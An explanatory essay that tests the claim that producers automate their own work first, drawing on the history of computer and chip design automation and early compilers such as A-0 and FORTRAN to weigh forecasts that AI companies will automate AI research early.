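# Do industries automate their own production work first? Historical precedents and what they suggest about AI companies

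## What is the claim that industries automate their own work first, and how can it be tested?

The claim that industries automate their own work first is that the firms and engineers who make a labour-saving technology use it on their own tasks before their customers use it on theirs. The best-known examples come from computing, where computer makers used computers to design later ones and programmers wrote compilers, which translate code in a higher-level language into instructions a machine can run.

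Interest in the pattern has grown with artificial intelligence. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build systems that write software and run experiments, which is also most of the work of building those systems. The research and engineering people do to make and improve AI systems is usually called AI R&D. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides it into four activities: generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (which includes writing code and collecting data), running them, and analysing the results. If producers tend to automate their own work early, AI R&D may be among the first kinds of work AI automates.

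A producer's own production work consists of the tasks by which it designs, makes or delivers its product. This excludes office work such as payroll, which a computer maker might run on its own machines just as any customer could. Self-use means that a producer applies its own technology, or its industry's, to its own production work. The adoption lag is the time between when a technology becomes usable and when a given group of users adopts it.

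### The argument in steps

Written out, the reasoning goes like this.

1. The producers of a technology know it better than anyone else does. They know what it can do and where it breaks, and they also know their own trade, so they can see where the two meet.
2. They control their own workplace. They can rearrange work around a new tool without first persuading a customer to do the same.
3. They need no outside licence. No regulator or professional body has to approve before an engineer changes how she checks a circuit.
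4. Producers therefore adopt the technology early in their own production work.
5. AI companies are producers of this kind.
6. AI companies may therefore automate AI R&D before anyone automates most other work.

The argument is missing a premise. Knowing a product well helps only if the product is good for making more of itself. A dishwasher company knows dishwashers well, but it can't use them to build more dishwashers. The conclusion also goes further than the steps support. In the fourth step, "early" compares producers with their customers, but the conclusion compares AI research with teaching, accounting and every other occupation. Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, questions this second comparison in its essay *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D*. It argues that a researcher's job requires reasoning, acting independently and keeping a long piece of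 work coherent, and that by the time AI can do all of that, it will be able to do most other jobs too.

Several writers on AI nonetheless defend the conclusion, mostly by reasoning from incentives. The forum post *AI development as the first fully-automated job* gives perhaps the plainest version. Its writer used to think AI development would be the last job to be automated, since automated AI developers could then automate everything else, but changed their mind because of the need for data. To automate a trade, an AI company may need help from people in that trade, who have reason to stall. AI developers accept the risk to their own skills, and AI development is the field they know best. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) predicts the same order for a different reason. Today's algorithms would need a huge amount of data to automate the whole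 economy, but on Forethought's account the plan is to first set off a run of AI-driven improvements in AI software.

*Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* (2025) argues that an AI company has reason to automate its own research first. The company knows its own bottlenecks, can record what its researchers do and train models to imitate them, and can shift resources toward whatever speeds up the work. The paper sees no point yet in automating anything else, except to raise capital or earn money. That is a large exception. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 about where companies would use AI that can automate research. In ten interviews, researchers said that serving customers takes computing power away from the company's own research;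 one guessed that $100,000 of computing might replace $1,000,000 of researchers' salaries. Also in ten interviews, researchers said that the need for investors and revenue would push companies to release their models. Both pressures are real, but the interviews can't show which will be stronger. The sample also leans toward people already interested in the question: 182 researchers received invitations, and seven of the 25 participants came from a literature search on terms such as "intelligence explosion".

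Incentives also don't determine when this automation will happen. In a dialogue summarised in Habryka's *AI Timelines*, Daniel Kokotajlo, then a forecaster at OpenAI, argued that much of the delay in commercial AI comes from making it fit for general consumers, so a company can use the same abilities internally sooner. He also admitted that he had been wrong to assume at least one company would pursue the fastest route to advanced AI with gusto, an assumption he now thought was off by a few years.

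None of these writers bases the case on what earlier industries did, and neither does Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which draws on benchmarks and the company's internal data. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, puts the chance of AI R&D with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 per cent or more, arguing from benchmark results and AI companies' announced goals. A forum commenter who expects slower automation does appeal to history. The thread, headed *I think the gap between AI R&D being 99% automatable and being …*, opens with the claim that the gap will last about one day. The commenter replies that the industrial and information revolutions suggest a minimum of roughly a decade, give or take five years, because the people whom machines would replace will resist. As an example, the commenter says existing software could do nearly all the work of property conveyancing,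 but doubts that any solicitors have replaced all their staff.

That reply rests on one person's impression of two very long periods, and conveyancers don't make the software. Case histories can help show whether the people who do make it behave differently.

### Timing, extent and feedback

The claim that an industry "automated its own work first" can mean any of three things. The first is that producers adopt the technology in their own production work before their customers adopt it in theirs. The second is that the technology takes over much of the producers' production work. The third is that this use makes the next product come sooner than it otherwise would have.

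A firm can automate its own work before its customers do and still save little time, as an invented example shows. Calder makes plotters, machines that draw engineering plans from coordinates. Its engineers start drawing their own plans on a prototype in January, and the first customer gets a plotter eighteen months later, so Calder fits the pattern on timing. But drawing takes up only 6 per cent of the engineers' hours, and the plotter does two-thirds of that drawing, or 4 per cent of their work. People still choose the mechanism, test the motors and negotiate with the foundry. A new model takes 30 months, ten for design and then twenty for casting and testing. Cutting the design stage by 4 per cent saves about twelve days, provided the engineers don't spend that time refining the drawings.

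Now suppose that Calder's machines did 80 per cent of the design work. Design would shrink from ten months to two, and the next model would take 22 months instead of 30. This is a real gain, but Calder can't repeat it. An even better plotter could save at most two months more, because casting and testing take as long as ever. Computer engineers know this limit as Amdahl's law: the parts of a process that have not sped up cap the pace of the whole. (It can also go the other way. If everyone at Calder were waiting for drawings, automating that 6 per cent might bring the next model forward by months.)

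These claims are easy to confuse because people in the AI debate use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. A research note from METR (2026), an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, lists several meanings. Some people use the phrase for any feedback in which a model's abilities help make better models. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to cause faster-than-exponential growth, and still others for fully autonomous growth. This last meaning concerns the extent of automation and does not require any particular rate of progress.

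Early use need not mean extensive use, either. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent that optimises an algorithm to a robot that helps pick apples. Many observers think that today's agents can reach only the low-hanging fruit, meaning the easiest improvements. A company could use such agents years before anyone else and still need people for most of its R&D.

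Extensive use also doesn't determine the size of the feedback, because the same amount of automation can produce very different gains. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, a newsletter essay, starts from an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that human researchers at a single AI company achieve efficiency gains of something like 400 per cent a year. In the essay's example, automation multiplies the research workforce by ten. The yearly gain might then rise tenfold, to 4,000 per cent, if researchers' time were the only constraint, but the essay treats this as unlikely. If people were already finding most of the practical improvements, the gain might only double to 800 per cent, or rise by a fifth to 480 per cent.

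Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, offer a way to put numbers on this. They draw AI progress as a network of influences and give each link an elasticity, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. Acceleration depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. To take invented figures: if tools that are 1 per cent better raise research output by 0.5 per cent, and 1 per cent more research output makes the next tools 0.4 per cent better, then one trip round the loop returns

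0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 per cent.

The next trip returns 0.04 per cent, and the extra gain soon dies away. In this toy version, each trip would return more than the one before only if the product were greater than one. Cunningham and colleagues conclude from a back-of-the-envelope calculation that the loops in current AI are not yet strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration, although they appear to be strengthening. Two of the researchers, in the METR note, call the calibration very loose and a first draft, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

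### Whose product, and whose work?

"Their own work" is also ambiguous. A firm may use its own product, as when Anthropic's engineers write code with Anthropic's model, Claude. Software developers call this dogfooding when staff use the product in their daily work, often before release and mainly to find its faults. An industry may also use the kind of product it makes without any firm using its own. A chip designer who buys design software from a specialist supplier is one example, and a robot maker with a rival's robots on its assembly line would be another. Or a profession may automate its own tasks, regardless of who employs its members. The programmers who wrote compilers worked both for computer makers and for those makers' customers.

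The argument about AI companies concerns producers, but some of the evidence for it is about programmers in general. Chan and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 47 per cent of developers said they used AI tools daily, but most developers don't work for AI companies. In a later note to *AI Timelines*, one participant reports having overestimated how much real-world use non-programmers would get out of AI agents. The participant had expected a good agent for booking flights and restaurants to arrive before agents could handle coding tasks of an hour or more. This fits the idea that software work is automated early. It is much weaker evidence that AI companies are ahead of customers that do the same work, such as a bank's software department, and those customers are the fairest comparison.

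### Five questions for each case

One can put the same questions to a chip maker in the 1960s and an AI company today.

1. Which task did the technology take over? "Design" is too broad an answer. Checking a circuit for errors and deciding what the circuit should do are different tasks, and a firm may automate the checking while people go on deciding.

2. Who adopted it first? The answer should name a firm, a supplier, a profession or a customer, since "the industry" may hide the fact that a customer paid for the tool or built it.

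3. After what lag? The clock has to start at the same point for everyone. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, from a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that AI companies often use new models for their own R&D before releasing them. This supports the timing claim, but rather cheaply, because nobody outside the company can use a model that it has not released. A more telling comparison starts when both producer and customer have a working version, and asks how long each takes to rely on it in routine work.

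4. What stayed manual? By Anthropic's count, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that the company merged in May 2026. People still chose most of the goals, and their review of all that code became a new bottleneck. A single percentage for one task says little about the rest of the job, which is why Epoch AI has split AI R&D into more than sixty tasks and rated each from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. Few historical cases offer anything so fine-grained, but even a short list of what people went on doing by hand helps to keep the extent claim honest.

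5. What happened to output and staff? For AI companies, Chan and colleagues propose tracking researcher headcount, how researchers spend their time, and the share of R&D spending that goes to capital. Measures of output need more care. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and the company itself says that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. For the feedback claim, the output to look for is the next product: whether it came sooner or improved more than the previous trend would suggest, and whether the firm got there with the same number of engineers or simply hired more of them.

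## How did computer and chip makers come to design their products with computers?

Computer makers began using their own machines to design new ones in the 1950s, within a few years of selling the first commercial models. They started with checking and paperwork. Over the next three decades, software also took over arranging parts, routing wires and much of the detailed logic design. Software that checks, simulates, lays out or generates electronic circuits is called electronic design automation (EDA).

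### Designing a computer on the Univac 1103

One of the earliest detailed accounts comes from Remington Rand Univac, a computer maker in St. Paul, Minnesota. Cray and Kisch (1954), in *A Progress Report on Computer Applications in Computer Design*, described how they used the company's 1103 computer to help design new machines. (Seymour Cray later became famous for his supercomputers.)

The new machines consisted of hundreds or thousands of copies of one plug-in part, a magnetic switch. Each switch combined signals from other switches and briefly stored the result. An engineer designed the machine by writing an equation for each switch to specify which signals should turn it on, such as A and B together or C alone. Writing all the equations took weeks or months, and Cray and Kisch reported no serious attempt to mechanise this work. Engineers used the 1103 only after the equations were written.

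The 1103's first job was to check the equations. A typist punched them onto paper tape, and the computer compared each one with the limits of the hardware. A switch could take at most four "or" inputs, each made up of at most four "and" inputs, and signals that had to combine also had to arrive on the same clock tick. Another program counted how many switches each switch fed, since it could drive only a limited number. Checking several thousand equations took people several weeks, but usually took the 1103 several hours. People also missed errors. Cray and Kisch estimated that a designer was hardly more likely to find every error than to have written all the equations correctly in the first place.

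The engineer next simulated the unbuilt machine on the 1103. He drew its control panel on squared paper, with all its buttons and lights. To test a multiplication, he marked the buttons he would have pressed, and the typist punched a 1 for each. The 1103 then solved the whole set of equations for every clock cycle and printed pictures of the panel, with a 1 for each lit lamp and a 0 for each dark one. If the answer was wrong, the engineer could usually find the fault from the pattern of lamps. He could also run short programs on the simulated machine.

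The physical layout came last. One chassis held up to 180 switches, so a machine with 2,000 switches needed twelve chassis. A poor arrangement meant too many wires between chassis, or wires that were too long. The 1103 assigned each switch to a position, then printed several hundred pages of wiring lists in a few hours, giving the length and colour of every wire.

According to Cray and Kisch, a machine designed this way still needed as much logical design as any other. Not all the time saved went into finishing sooner. Engineers could now complete several competing designs and compare their parts and speed, which may have improved the final machine without getting it finished any earlier.

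Vraa (2009), in *Evolution of Mechanized Design, Automated Design, Computer-Aided Design*, a history he compiled with other Univac veterans, also credits much of Univac's head start to classified government contracts, which gave its engineers money and access to computers when few people had either. But when the design programs later moved to a newer model, the Univac 1108, the defence division's only 1108 belonged to its controller, the head of finance, whose own jobs had priority. Univac thus put its office work ahead of its production work, and the engineers waited years for a machine under their own control.

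### IBM's design systems

IBM came to design automation through the need to track design changes. Draftsmen drew the diagrams of its early electronic computers, and engineers marked later changes on the prints by hand. As the machines grew more complex, IBM struggled to keep track of which changes each product had received. In 1958 two of its engineers, P. W. Case and R. Simek, built a system called Engineering Change Control, which kept a database of the current version of each product and triggered the installation of changes at customers' sites. *Design Automation in IBM*, a 1981 history by Case, Correia and colleagues, counts this as the first system application of computers in IBM's development work, although various IBM laboratories had already written design-checking programs in the mid-1950s.

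A larger system followed at once. *The Recording, Checking, and Printing of Logic Diagrams*, a 1958 conference paper by Kloomok, Case and Graff, describes how IBM was using its 704 and 705 computers to help design the new 7000 series. An engineer sketched the logic freehand on a form with room for 45 blocks. Clerks then coded the sketch for punched cards, a job that took about a week to learn and required no knowledge of circuits. The computer used the cards to check the logic against the design rules, print a clean diagram, work out the wiring of the panels and list the parts to order. It followed rules that engineers had written, and Kloomok and colleagues stressed that it did not replace the engineer's "design judgment and knowledge".

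IBM's example is weaker evidence for the timing claim than it first appears. Aircraft makers were running engineering calculations on IBM's 701 from about 1953, so some customers were using IBM computers in their production work well before the 7000 series. IBM was early in using computers to design computers, but only computer makers did that work, so this is little evidence that IBM automated its production work before its customers did.

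Each new kind of circuit required a new generation of design software. Case and colleagues set out how the machines and the software grew together:

| Circuit technology | Typical large computer | Logic circuits in it | Computers that ran the design software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard cards of transistor circuits | 7094 II | 9,000 | 704 and 705 |
| Small modules on etched boards | 3033 | 90,000 | 7094 and System/360 |
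| Chips with hundreds of circuits each | 3081 | 460,000 | System/370 |

The last column shows one generation of computers being used to design the next. IBM designed the 7094 line with the help of the 704 and 705, then ran the next generation of design software on the 7094. The circuit counts show how much more there was to design, but not how much of the growth the software caused. Case and colleagues, who built much of the software, believe that computers made the growth possible.

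Engineers had mixed feelings about designing with computers. Early users lost flexibility because the programs fixed even trivial things, such as where a block could sit on the page. A draftsman would recognise two slightly different spellings as the name of the same wire, but the computer rejected them. Engineers also had to check details early that they used to leave until late in a project. Routing the lines on a diagram was hard, and IBM's programmers took several years to produce diagrams that looked as good as the hand-drawn ones. Engineers used the programs anyway because the programs reduced errors and the work of entering data.

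IBM also let its engineers overrule the software. If an engineer had already chosen a pin or wire, the program kept that choice and worked around it. Much later, in the 1970s, IBM's layout programs typically completed at least 96 per cent of the connections on a chip, and people added the rest at a screen.

Sometimes the engineers had to change the computer to suit the software. Every chip needs tests that reveal manufacturing faults, and the number of possible tests is enormous. A circuit with *n* inputs and *m* storage elements can be in at least

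2ⁿ⁺ᵐ

different situations. With 20 inputs and 30 storage elements, a tester that tried a million situations a second would need more than 35 years. Software could find a small set of good tests for circuits without storage, but it struggled with the rest. An IBM engineer, E. Eichelberger, proposed linking all the storage elements in a chain so that the tester could load and read them directly. The software then had to deal only with the logic between them. The price was a set of rules that every designer had to follow.

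### Simulation, layout and synthesis

A technician can fix a circuit board by adding a wire, but repairing a finished chip is uneconomical, so a design error meant making the chip again. Chip designs were also growing quickly. Lattin (1979), writing from Intel, warned in *VLSI Design Methodology* that a chip of 100,000 transistors would take 60 person-years or more to design with existing methods. Three kinds of software dealt with different parts of this work.

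**Circuit simulation** predicts the voltages and currents in a circuit before anyone builds it. The best-known program is SPICE, which Larry Nagel and Donald Pederson developed at the University of California, Berkeley. SPICE turns an engineer's list of components and connections into equations, mainly using the rule that the current flowing into any junction equals the current flowing out, and solves them at each of many tiny time steps. In a simplified example, a wire charges through a transistor from a 5-volt supply and closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each step, so its voltage goes from 0 to 0.5, then to 0.95, and so on towards 5. The engineer can see whether the voltage rises enough before the next clock tick. The method is accurate but slow. At Intel in the 1970s, it could handle only a few hundred transistors at once, and engineers did most of their design with pencil and paper.

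**Placement and routing** arrange the parts of a chip and connect them. No program can try every arrangement of thousands of parts, so designers settle for a good one. A popular method, simulated annealing, starts from any arrangement and keeps swapping parts at random. It keeps every swap that shortens the wires. It also keeps some that lengthen them, with a probability of

e^(−Δ/T),

where Δ is the added length and T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. Early on the program therefore accepts many bad swaps, which helps it escape arrangements that no single swap can improve. Towards the end it accepts almost none. A router then finds paths for the wires. In the classic method, it numbers the squares of a grid outward from one end of a wire, going around anything in the way, until it reaches the other end and can trace the shortest path back. IBM had simulated annealing in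 production by 1981, according to Darringer, Davidson and colleagues (2000), in *EDA in IBM*.

**Logic synthesis** automates the most of the engineer's own job, because it produces the logic gates that Cray and Kisch's colleagues had to specify themselves. The engineer describes what each storage register should hold after every tick of the clock, and the software turns that description into gates. It also simplifies the logic. If an engineer writes "on if A and B, or if A and not B", the value of B makes no difference, so the software can replace the whole expression with A. It then picks suitable gates from a library of ready-made cells.

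IBM first used synthesis in production in 1982, on chips for its mainframes. Darringer and colleagues attribute its success to settling for designs that were good enough. Earlier programs had looked for the smallest possible logic, which required calculations that grew exponentially. IBM's team noticed that its engineers' designs weren't optimal, so the software only had to meet the same limits on speed, size and ease of testing as the engineers did. It worked by making many small improvements to a design.

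Intel followed with the 386 processor of 1985 and the 486 of 1989. *Coping with the Complexity of Microprocessor Design at Intel* (Gelsinger, Kirkpatrick and colleagues, 2016) is a first-hand account by people who helped build the tools and the chips, and who caution that some of their recollections may be wrong. Intel's earlier attempt, in the mid-1970s, had failed. It wrote the kind of logic simulator that mainframe makers already used, but the simulator's standard gates did not match the clever circuits in Intel's 8086 processor, and it gave engineers too many irrelevant warnings. By the time of the 386, Intel had moved to a kind of circuit that worked well with standard cells. For both the 386 and the 486, it relied heavily on research software from Berkeley, including programs written by graduate students.

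For the 486's control logic, which was irregular and tedious to design, Intel's system turned a written description into a finished layout without anyone drawing the circuit. Engineers still laid out the datapath, the part that does the arithmetic, by hand because they could make it smaller and faster that way. The chip had 1.2 million transistors, more than four times as many as the 386, and the design team eventually grew to about 100 people. Gelsinger and colleagues think Intel would have needed a much larger team without the system. That is plausible, but Intel never designed the same chip without it, so there is no direct comparison.

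Intel, too, usually automated the checking of designs long before their synthesis. Gelsinger and colleagues explain that checking was the most painful task at each level of design, from the shapes on the chip up to its logic. Errors in automated checking are also easier to manage, because a wrong warning wastes an engineer's time but the engineer can still catch it. The most important work left to people was deciding what the chip should do and writing that down precisely. Even after several generations of Pentium processors, Intel had no software that turned a higher-level idea into that written description. Engineers had largely stopped drawing gates, and the logic designer's job came to resemble programming.

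Not everyone at Intel welcomed the new design methods. Each project wanted its own special cells in the shared library, and many designers were reluctant to give up control over details. The layout staff on the first Pentium had a new editor that let them work with symbols, but they kept drawing shapes one at a time. After they received basic training and a few more tools, their productivity tripled within weeks. The argument that producers adopt their own tools early assumes that they control their own workplaces. Even if they do, their staff can be as attached to old habits as their customers' staff.

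### Whose computers and whose software?

In the early 1980s, microprocessors were too weak to be a practical tool for designing new ones, even for a company that understood them as well as Intel did. Intel's 386 team worked on IBM mainframes instead, eventually a 3081, which had 460,000 logic circuits by IBM's count. Intel moved its design work to workstations only late in the 486 project. Its engineers were then eager to develop the 486 on 386 machines and the Pentium on 486 machines.

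IBM, by contrast, never stopped using its own machines. By 1990 it was running simulations on large numbers of its own workstations. It also built computers solely to simulate other computers. One of these, the Engineering Verification Engine, could simulate a complete multiprocessor system at 250 to 1,000 clock cycles a second, compared with half a cycle a second for software on an IBM mainframe. These figures come from Darringer and colleagues, writing from inside the company, but they are measurements of speed on a defined task. Darringer and colleagues also report that IBM found 84 per cent of the logic errors in the 3081 through simulation before it built any hardware, and that by 2000 the usual standard was above 96 per cent.

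Development of chip design software moved from the chip makers to outside suppliers. In the 1970s there was little design software to buy, so General Electric, RCA, Texas Instruments and Intel wrote their own tools and kept large departments to maintain them, as EEJournal recounts. Specialist firms appeared in the early 1980s, first selling workstations with design software and later the software alone. The Computer History Museum's *1966*, a page on the origins of computer-aided chip design, traces the logic synthesis products of two of these firms, Cadence and Synopsys, to university research. Berkeley gave its software away, which at first helped Intel and later helped companies that sold tools to Intel's competitors.

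Chip makers began buying software for common tasks but kept their own programmers writing tools for the newest technology. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan describes this shift in placement and routing. In 1999 Intel was using more than 100 programs, some its own and some from vendors, to design, check and test its processors, according to *Designing for Success* (Spirakis 1999), an introduction to an issue of the company's technical journal. IBM replaced its in-house languages for describing hardware with industry standards, although its own languages had suited its purposes better for several years. It also let an outside company sell two of its simulation machines.

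Chip makers were therefore still using their industry's technology in their own work, but often another firm had made it. A chip maker that bought its design software from Synopsys could get no lead over a rival that bought the same program, except by adapting its designs and staff to the software faster. Buying from shared suppliers also spread the cost of better tools over the whole industry, and few firms could have spent as much alone.

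### Machine learning and design agents

AI companies have recently begun to use AI to design their own chips. Google designs machine-learning chips called tensor processing units (TPUs). In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, most of them at Google, trained a neural network to place a chip's macros, which are large blocks such as memories. The network puts the macros on a grid one at a time, other software fills in the small cells around them, and the network receives a score based on the estimated length and crowding of the wires. Over many attempts it learns to place macros with better scores, and it can train on older designs before it sees a new one.

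The paper's main claim was that the method took under six hours to produce layouts that matched or beat those of human experts in power use, speed and area. Google now calls the system AlphaChip and reports having used it on three generations of its TPU chips.

Other researchers doubt that Google's method beats existing software. In 2023 Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, tested Google's public code on public designs, after rebuilding parts that Google had not released. Simulated annealing and a commercial tool often did as well or better. The team also found that Google's code started from a rough placement from another commercial program and did worse without it. Google's researchers replied in 2024 that the San Diego team had not first trained the system on older designs, had used far less computing power and had stopped training too early.

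The San Diego study left out the practice, so it did not test the full method. But outsiders can't see the TPU designs behind Google's strongest results, so they can't repeat the comparison. Google's continued use of AlphaChip in TPUs is decent evidence that its engineers find it useful. It is much weaker evidence of how far AlphaChip is ahead of a well-tuned conventional program, which is what the critics questioned.

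Nvidia, whose chips train most AI models, has built several tools for its own engineers. One lays out standard cells. Bill Dally, the company's chief scientist, said in 2022 that moving a cell library to a new manufacturing process used to take about ten people most of a year, and that the tool could do most of the cells in a few days on a couple of Nvidia's own processors. Another tool designs arithmetic circuits. In a published comparison, its best 64-bit adder was as fast as one from a leading commercial program and took up 25 per cent less area. The adder result covers only a narrow task, Dally's figures are the company's own account of its savings, and neither shows how much sooner a whole chip was ready.

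Nvidia also adapted language models to its internal documents and code. *ChipNeMo* (2023) tested them on answering engineers' questions, writing short scripts for design software and summarising bug reports. These are support tasks, similar to the records and lists IBM began with.

The design agents of 2025 and 2026 are meant to do more than earlier tools. They can write a hardware description, run a simulator, read the errors and try again. Synopsys announced plans for such agents in 2025, and in early 2026 Cadence introduced one that it claimed could make some design and checking work up to ten times as productive. Google's coding agent AlphaEvolve suggested a small simplification to a circuit in an upcoming TPU, and engineers checked the change before adopting it.

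Independent measurements are scarcer and soon go out of date. In mid-2025 Nvidia researchers released a test of 783 hardware design problems, and the best models then available solved no more than 34 per cent of the code-writing problems on the first attempt. Writing the description, which neither Univac nor Intel had managed to automate, was therefore still hard for AI in 2025. Models have improved a great deal since, so the result is a poor guide to what agents can do now. Engineers still decide what a chip is for and approve the design before it goes to the factory, where a mistake can cause months of delay.

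## Did programmers automate programming before other work?

Computers automated calculation before they automated programming. Companies and governments bought computers to do arithmetic that people had done by hand, and programming grew into an occupation because somebody had to write the machines' instructions. *When Technology Became Language* (Nofre, Priestley and Alberts, 2014) describes how computer builders compared the new machines, function by function, with the women who had carried out large calculations until the 1940s. Programmers began to automate parts of their own work in the early 1950s, within a few years of the first commercial computers.

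### Coding by hand

In the early 1950s a programmer usually wrote the machine's own instructions, one at a time. Suppose a program had to work out (x + y) × t. The programmer might keep x, y and t in storage locations 200, 201 and 202, and write four instructions: bring in the number at 200, add the number at 201, multiply by the number at 202, and store the result at 203. Each instruction was a number, so "bring in the number at 200" might become 10200. If she later added an instruction at the start, all the others moved down one place, and she had to correct every jump from one part of the program to another. Assembly languages let programmers write short names instead of numbers, but they still wrote roughly one line per instruction.

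Early computers made programming harder. Most had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic, which handles very large and very small numbers by keeping track of the decimal point, so programmers had to build it out of simpler operations. The machines also had very little memory. IBM's Selective Sequence Electronic Calculator, which ran from about 1948 to 1952, could store 150 words and read most of its data from paper tapes glued into loops. In one long calculation, an error kept appearing and disappearing. Someone eventually found that the tape had a twist in it, which made the machine read the numbers backwards on every second turn.

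Programmers saved effort by copying one another's work. In *Keynote Address*, a talk at a conference on the history of programming languages, Grace Hopper (1978) recalled programming the Mark I computer at Harvard during the Second World War. She and her colleagues kept useful pieces of code, later called subroutines, in notebooks, and if she needed code to compute a sine, she copied a colleague's. They numbered the lines of each subroutine from zero, so whoever copied it had to add its new starting position to every address, and programmers often added wrongly. They also misread handwriting, mistaking a 4 for the symbol for a space or a B for 13.

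Between October 1951 and May 1952 Hopper, who by then worked at the company that built the Univac, wrote A-0, a program that assembled other programs from subroutines. The programmer listed a "call word" for each subroutine, followed by its inputs and outputs. The computer then fetched each subroutine from a library, adjusted its addresses and wrote the subroutines out one after another.

Jumps were the difficult part because A-0 went through the list only once. For a backward jump, it could look up where it had put the earlier piece. For a forward jump, the destination was not yet known, so A-0 pointed the jump to a reserved spot at the end of memory and left a flag for the later piece. When it reached that piece, it found the flag and added a second jump from the reserved spot to the right place. Hopper took the idea from basketball. Under the women's rules of her college days, she couldn't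 run with the ball, so she threw it to a teammate, ran ahead and got it back.

A person still had to choose the subroutines and put them in order. Grace Hopper said she had always disliked the name "automatic programming" for this reason, and that the sales department had come up with it (Computer History Museum, *Oral History of Captain Grace Hopper*, 1980).

### FORTRAN and the cost of programming

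FORTRAN, which IBM released for its 704 computer in April 1957, took over much more of the job. John Backus, who led the project, had proposed it in late 1953 on grounds of cost. Backus (1981), in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, sets out the reasoning. A computer centre's programmers usually cost at least as much as the computer, and debugging took up between a quarter and a half of the computer's time. If people and machine cost the same, programming and debugging together came to as much as

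1/2 + (1/2 × 1/2) = 3/4

of the cost of running the centre. With debugging at a quarter of machine time, the share was still 5/8. Backus worked this out from typical salaries and computer rents, and he expected the share to rise as computers got cheaper.

With FORTRAN, a programmer could write a formula almost as a mathematician would. This statement finds a root of a quadratic equation:

`ROOT = (-(B/2.0) + SQRTF((B/2.0)**2 - A*C))/A`

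Here `*` means "multiply", `**` means "to the power of" and `SQRTF` takes a square root. Backus, Beeber and colleagues explain in *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System* how the compiler turned such a statement into instructions. It used the brackets and the ordinary rules of algebra to give each operation a level, and the levels determined the order of the operations. It also removed repeated work, so the finished program calculated B/2 once even though the formula contains it twice.

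Loops required more planning by the compiler. To repeat a calculation for each of a thousand items, the programmer wrote a single line, and the compiler supplied the instructions for counting, moving to the next item and stopping at the end. The 704 had three index registers, counters that let an instruction step through a list. The compiler first wrote the program as though the machine had plenty of them, then estimated how often each part would run and used the estimates to assign the three real registers.

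Backus's team put most of its effort into making the finished programs fast. Earlier systems had slowed computers down by a factor of five or ten. Users could tolerate this because their programs already spent most of their time doing floating-point arithmetic in software, which hid the slowdown. The 704 did this arithmetic in hardware, ten times as fast, so the slowdown would have been obvious. The team believed that if FORTRAN's programs ran at only half the speed of hand-written ones, few people would accept it.

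In one early job, a programmer took a one-day course and then wrote 47 FORTRAN statements in four hours. The 704 turned them into about 1,000 instructions in six minutes. The first answer was wrong, so he looked at the output, found the faulty statement and rewrote it. He estimated that coding the job by hand would have taken three days, plus debugging. Backus and colleagues admit that a single case, picked by the people who built the system, is seldom a good measure. Still, in this job the compiler did the coding, while the programmer chose the method and had to find his own mistake.

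### How strongly did programmers resist?

Many accounts of early computing have programmers fighting the automation of their craft, and much of the evidence comes from Hopper and Backus themselves.

"I had a running compiler and nobody would touch it," Hopper said in a remark quoted in ITPro's *Profile*. People had told her that computers could only do arithmetic. In her 1978 talk, she described taking 200 copies of her paper on A-0 to a meeting in Pittsburgh in May 1952 and carrying about 100 home. Because the field was so small, handing out the other 100 was not an obvious failure. She also named early users of A-2, the successor to A-0. The chemical company DuPont was the first customer to try it, and by late 1953 the Army Map Service, New York University, the laboratory at Livermore and several Navy offices had used it. Some had written letters saying that it saved them time. Any initial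 refusal to use her compiler therefore lasted perhaps a year.

A-0 was also probably not a compiler in today's sense. A sceptical blog post, Shape of Code's *Grace Hopper*, compares it to a link-loader, a program that joins finished pieces of code together. *Programming Paradigms*, a 1995 magazine column, says that what Hopper called compilation was really macro expansion, in which the computer replaces a short name with a stored block of code. Hopper herself told an audience in 1978 that people would no longer call A-0 a compiler. A-0 was still useful, but it automated copying and address arithmetic rather than the translation of formulas, which came later.

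In the mid-1950s Hopper promoted compilers as a replacement for the "coder", a junior employee who turned a programmer's flow chart into machine instructions. Historians have found little evidence that many workplaces employed coders. At a 1954 MIT conference, only eight of more than 50 participants said that their groups separated programming from coding. In most places, then, compilers took over one task from programmers who kept the rest of their work.

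In *Programming in America in the 1950s*, Backus describes a proud "priesthood" of programmers who wanted help with clerical drudgery but scorned any plan to let ordinary people program. His main example is the compiler that J. Halcombe Laning and Neal Zierler had running at MIT by January 1954. Other programmers almost completely ignored it, although it accepted algebraic formulas three years before FORTRAN did.

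Backus calls these recollections biased, and the essay gives good reason to be careful with them. For years he had told people that he got the idea of using algebra in FORTRAN from a demonstration of Laning and Zierler's compiler. Then Laning sent him a copy of a letter Backus had written in May 1954, which showed that the FORTRAN project was under way before he saw the demonstration.

Few people could have used Laning and Zierler's compiler even if they had admired it, so pride may not explain its neglect, either. It ran on Whirlwind, a one-of-a-kind machine, and made programs about ten times slower. Elsewhere in the essay, Backus compares two other systems from 1954. An elegant one for the ILLIAC, also a one-of-a-kind machine, stayed obscure, while his own clumsier Speedcoding spread to many of the eighteen IBM 701 installations.

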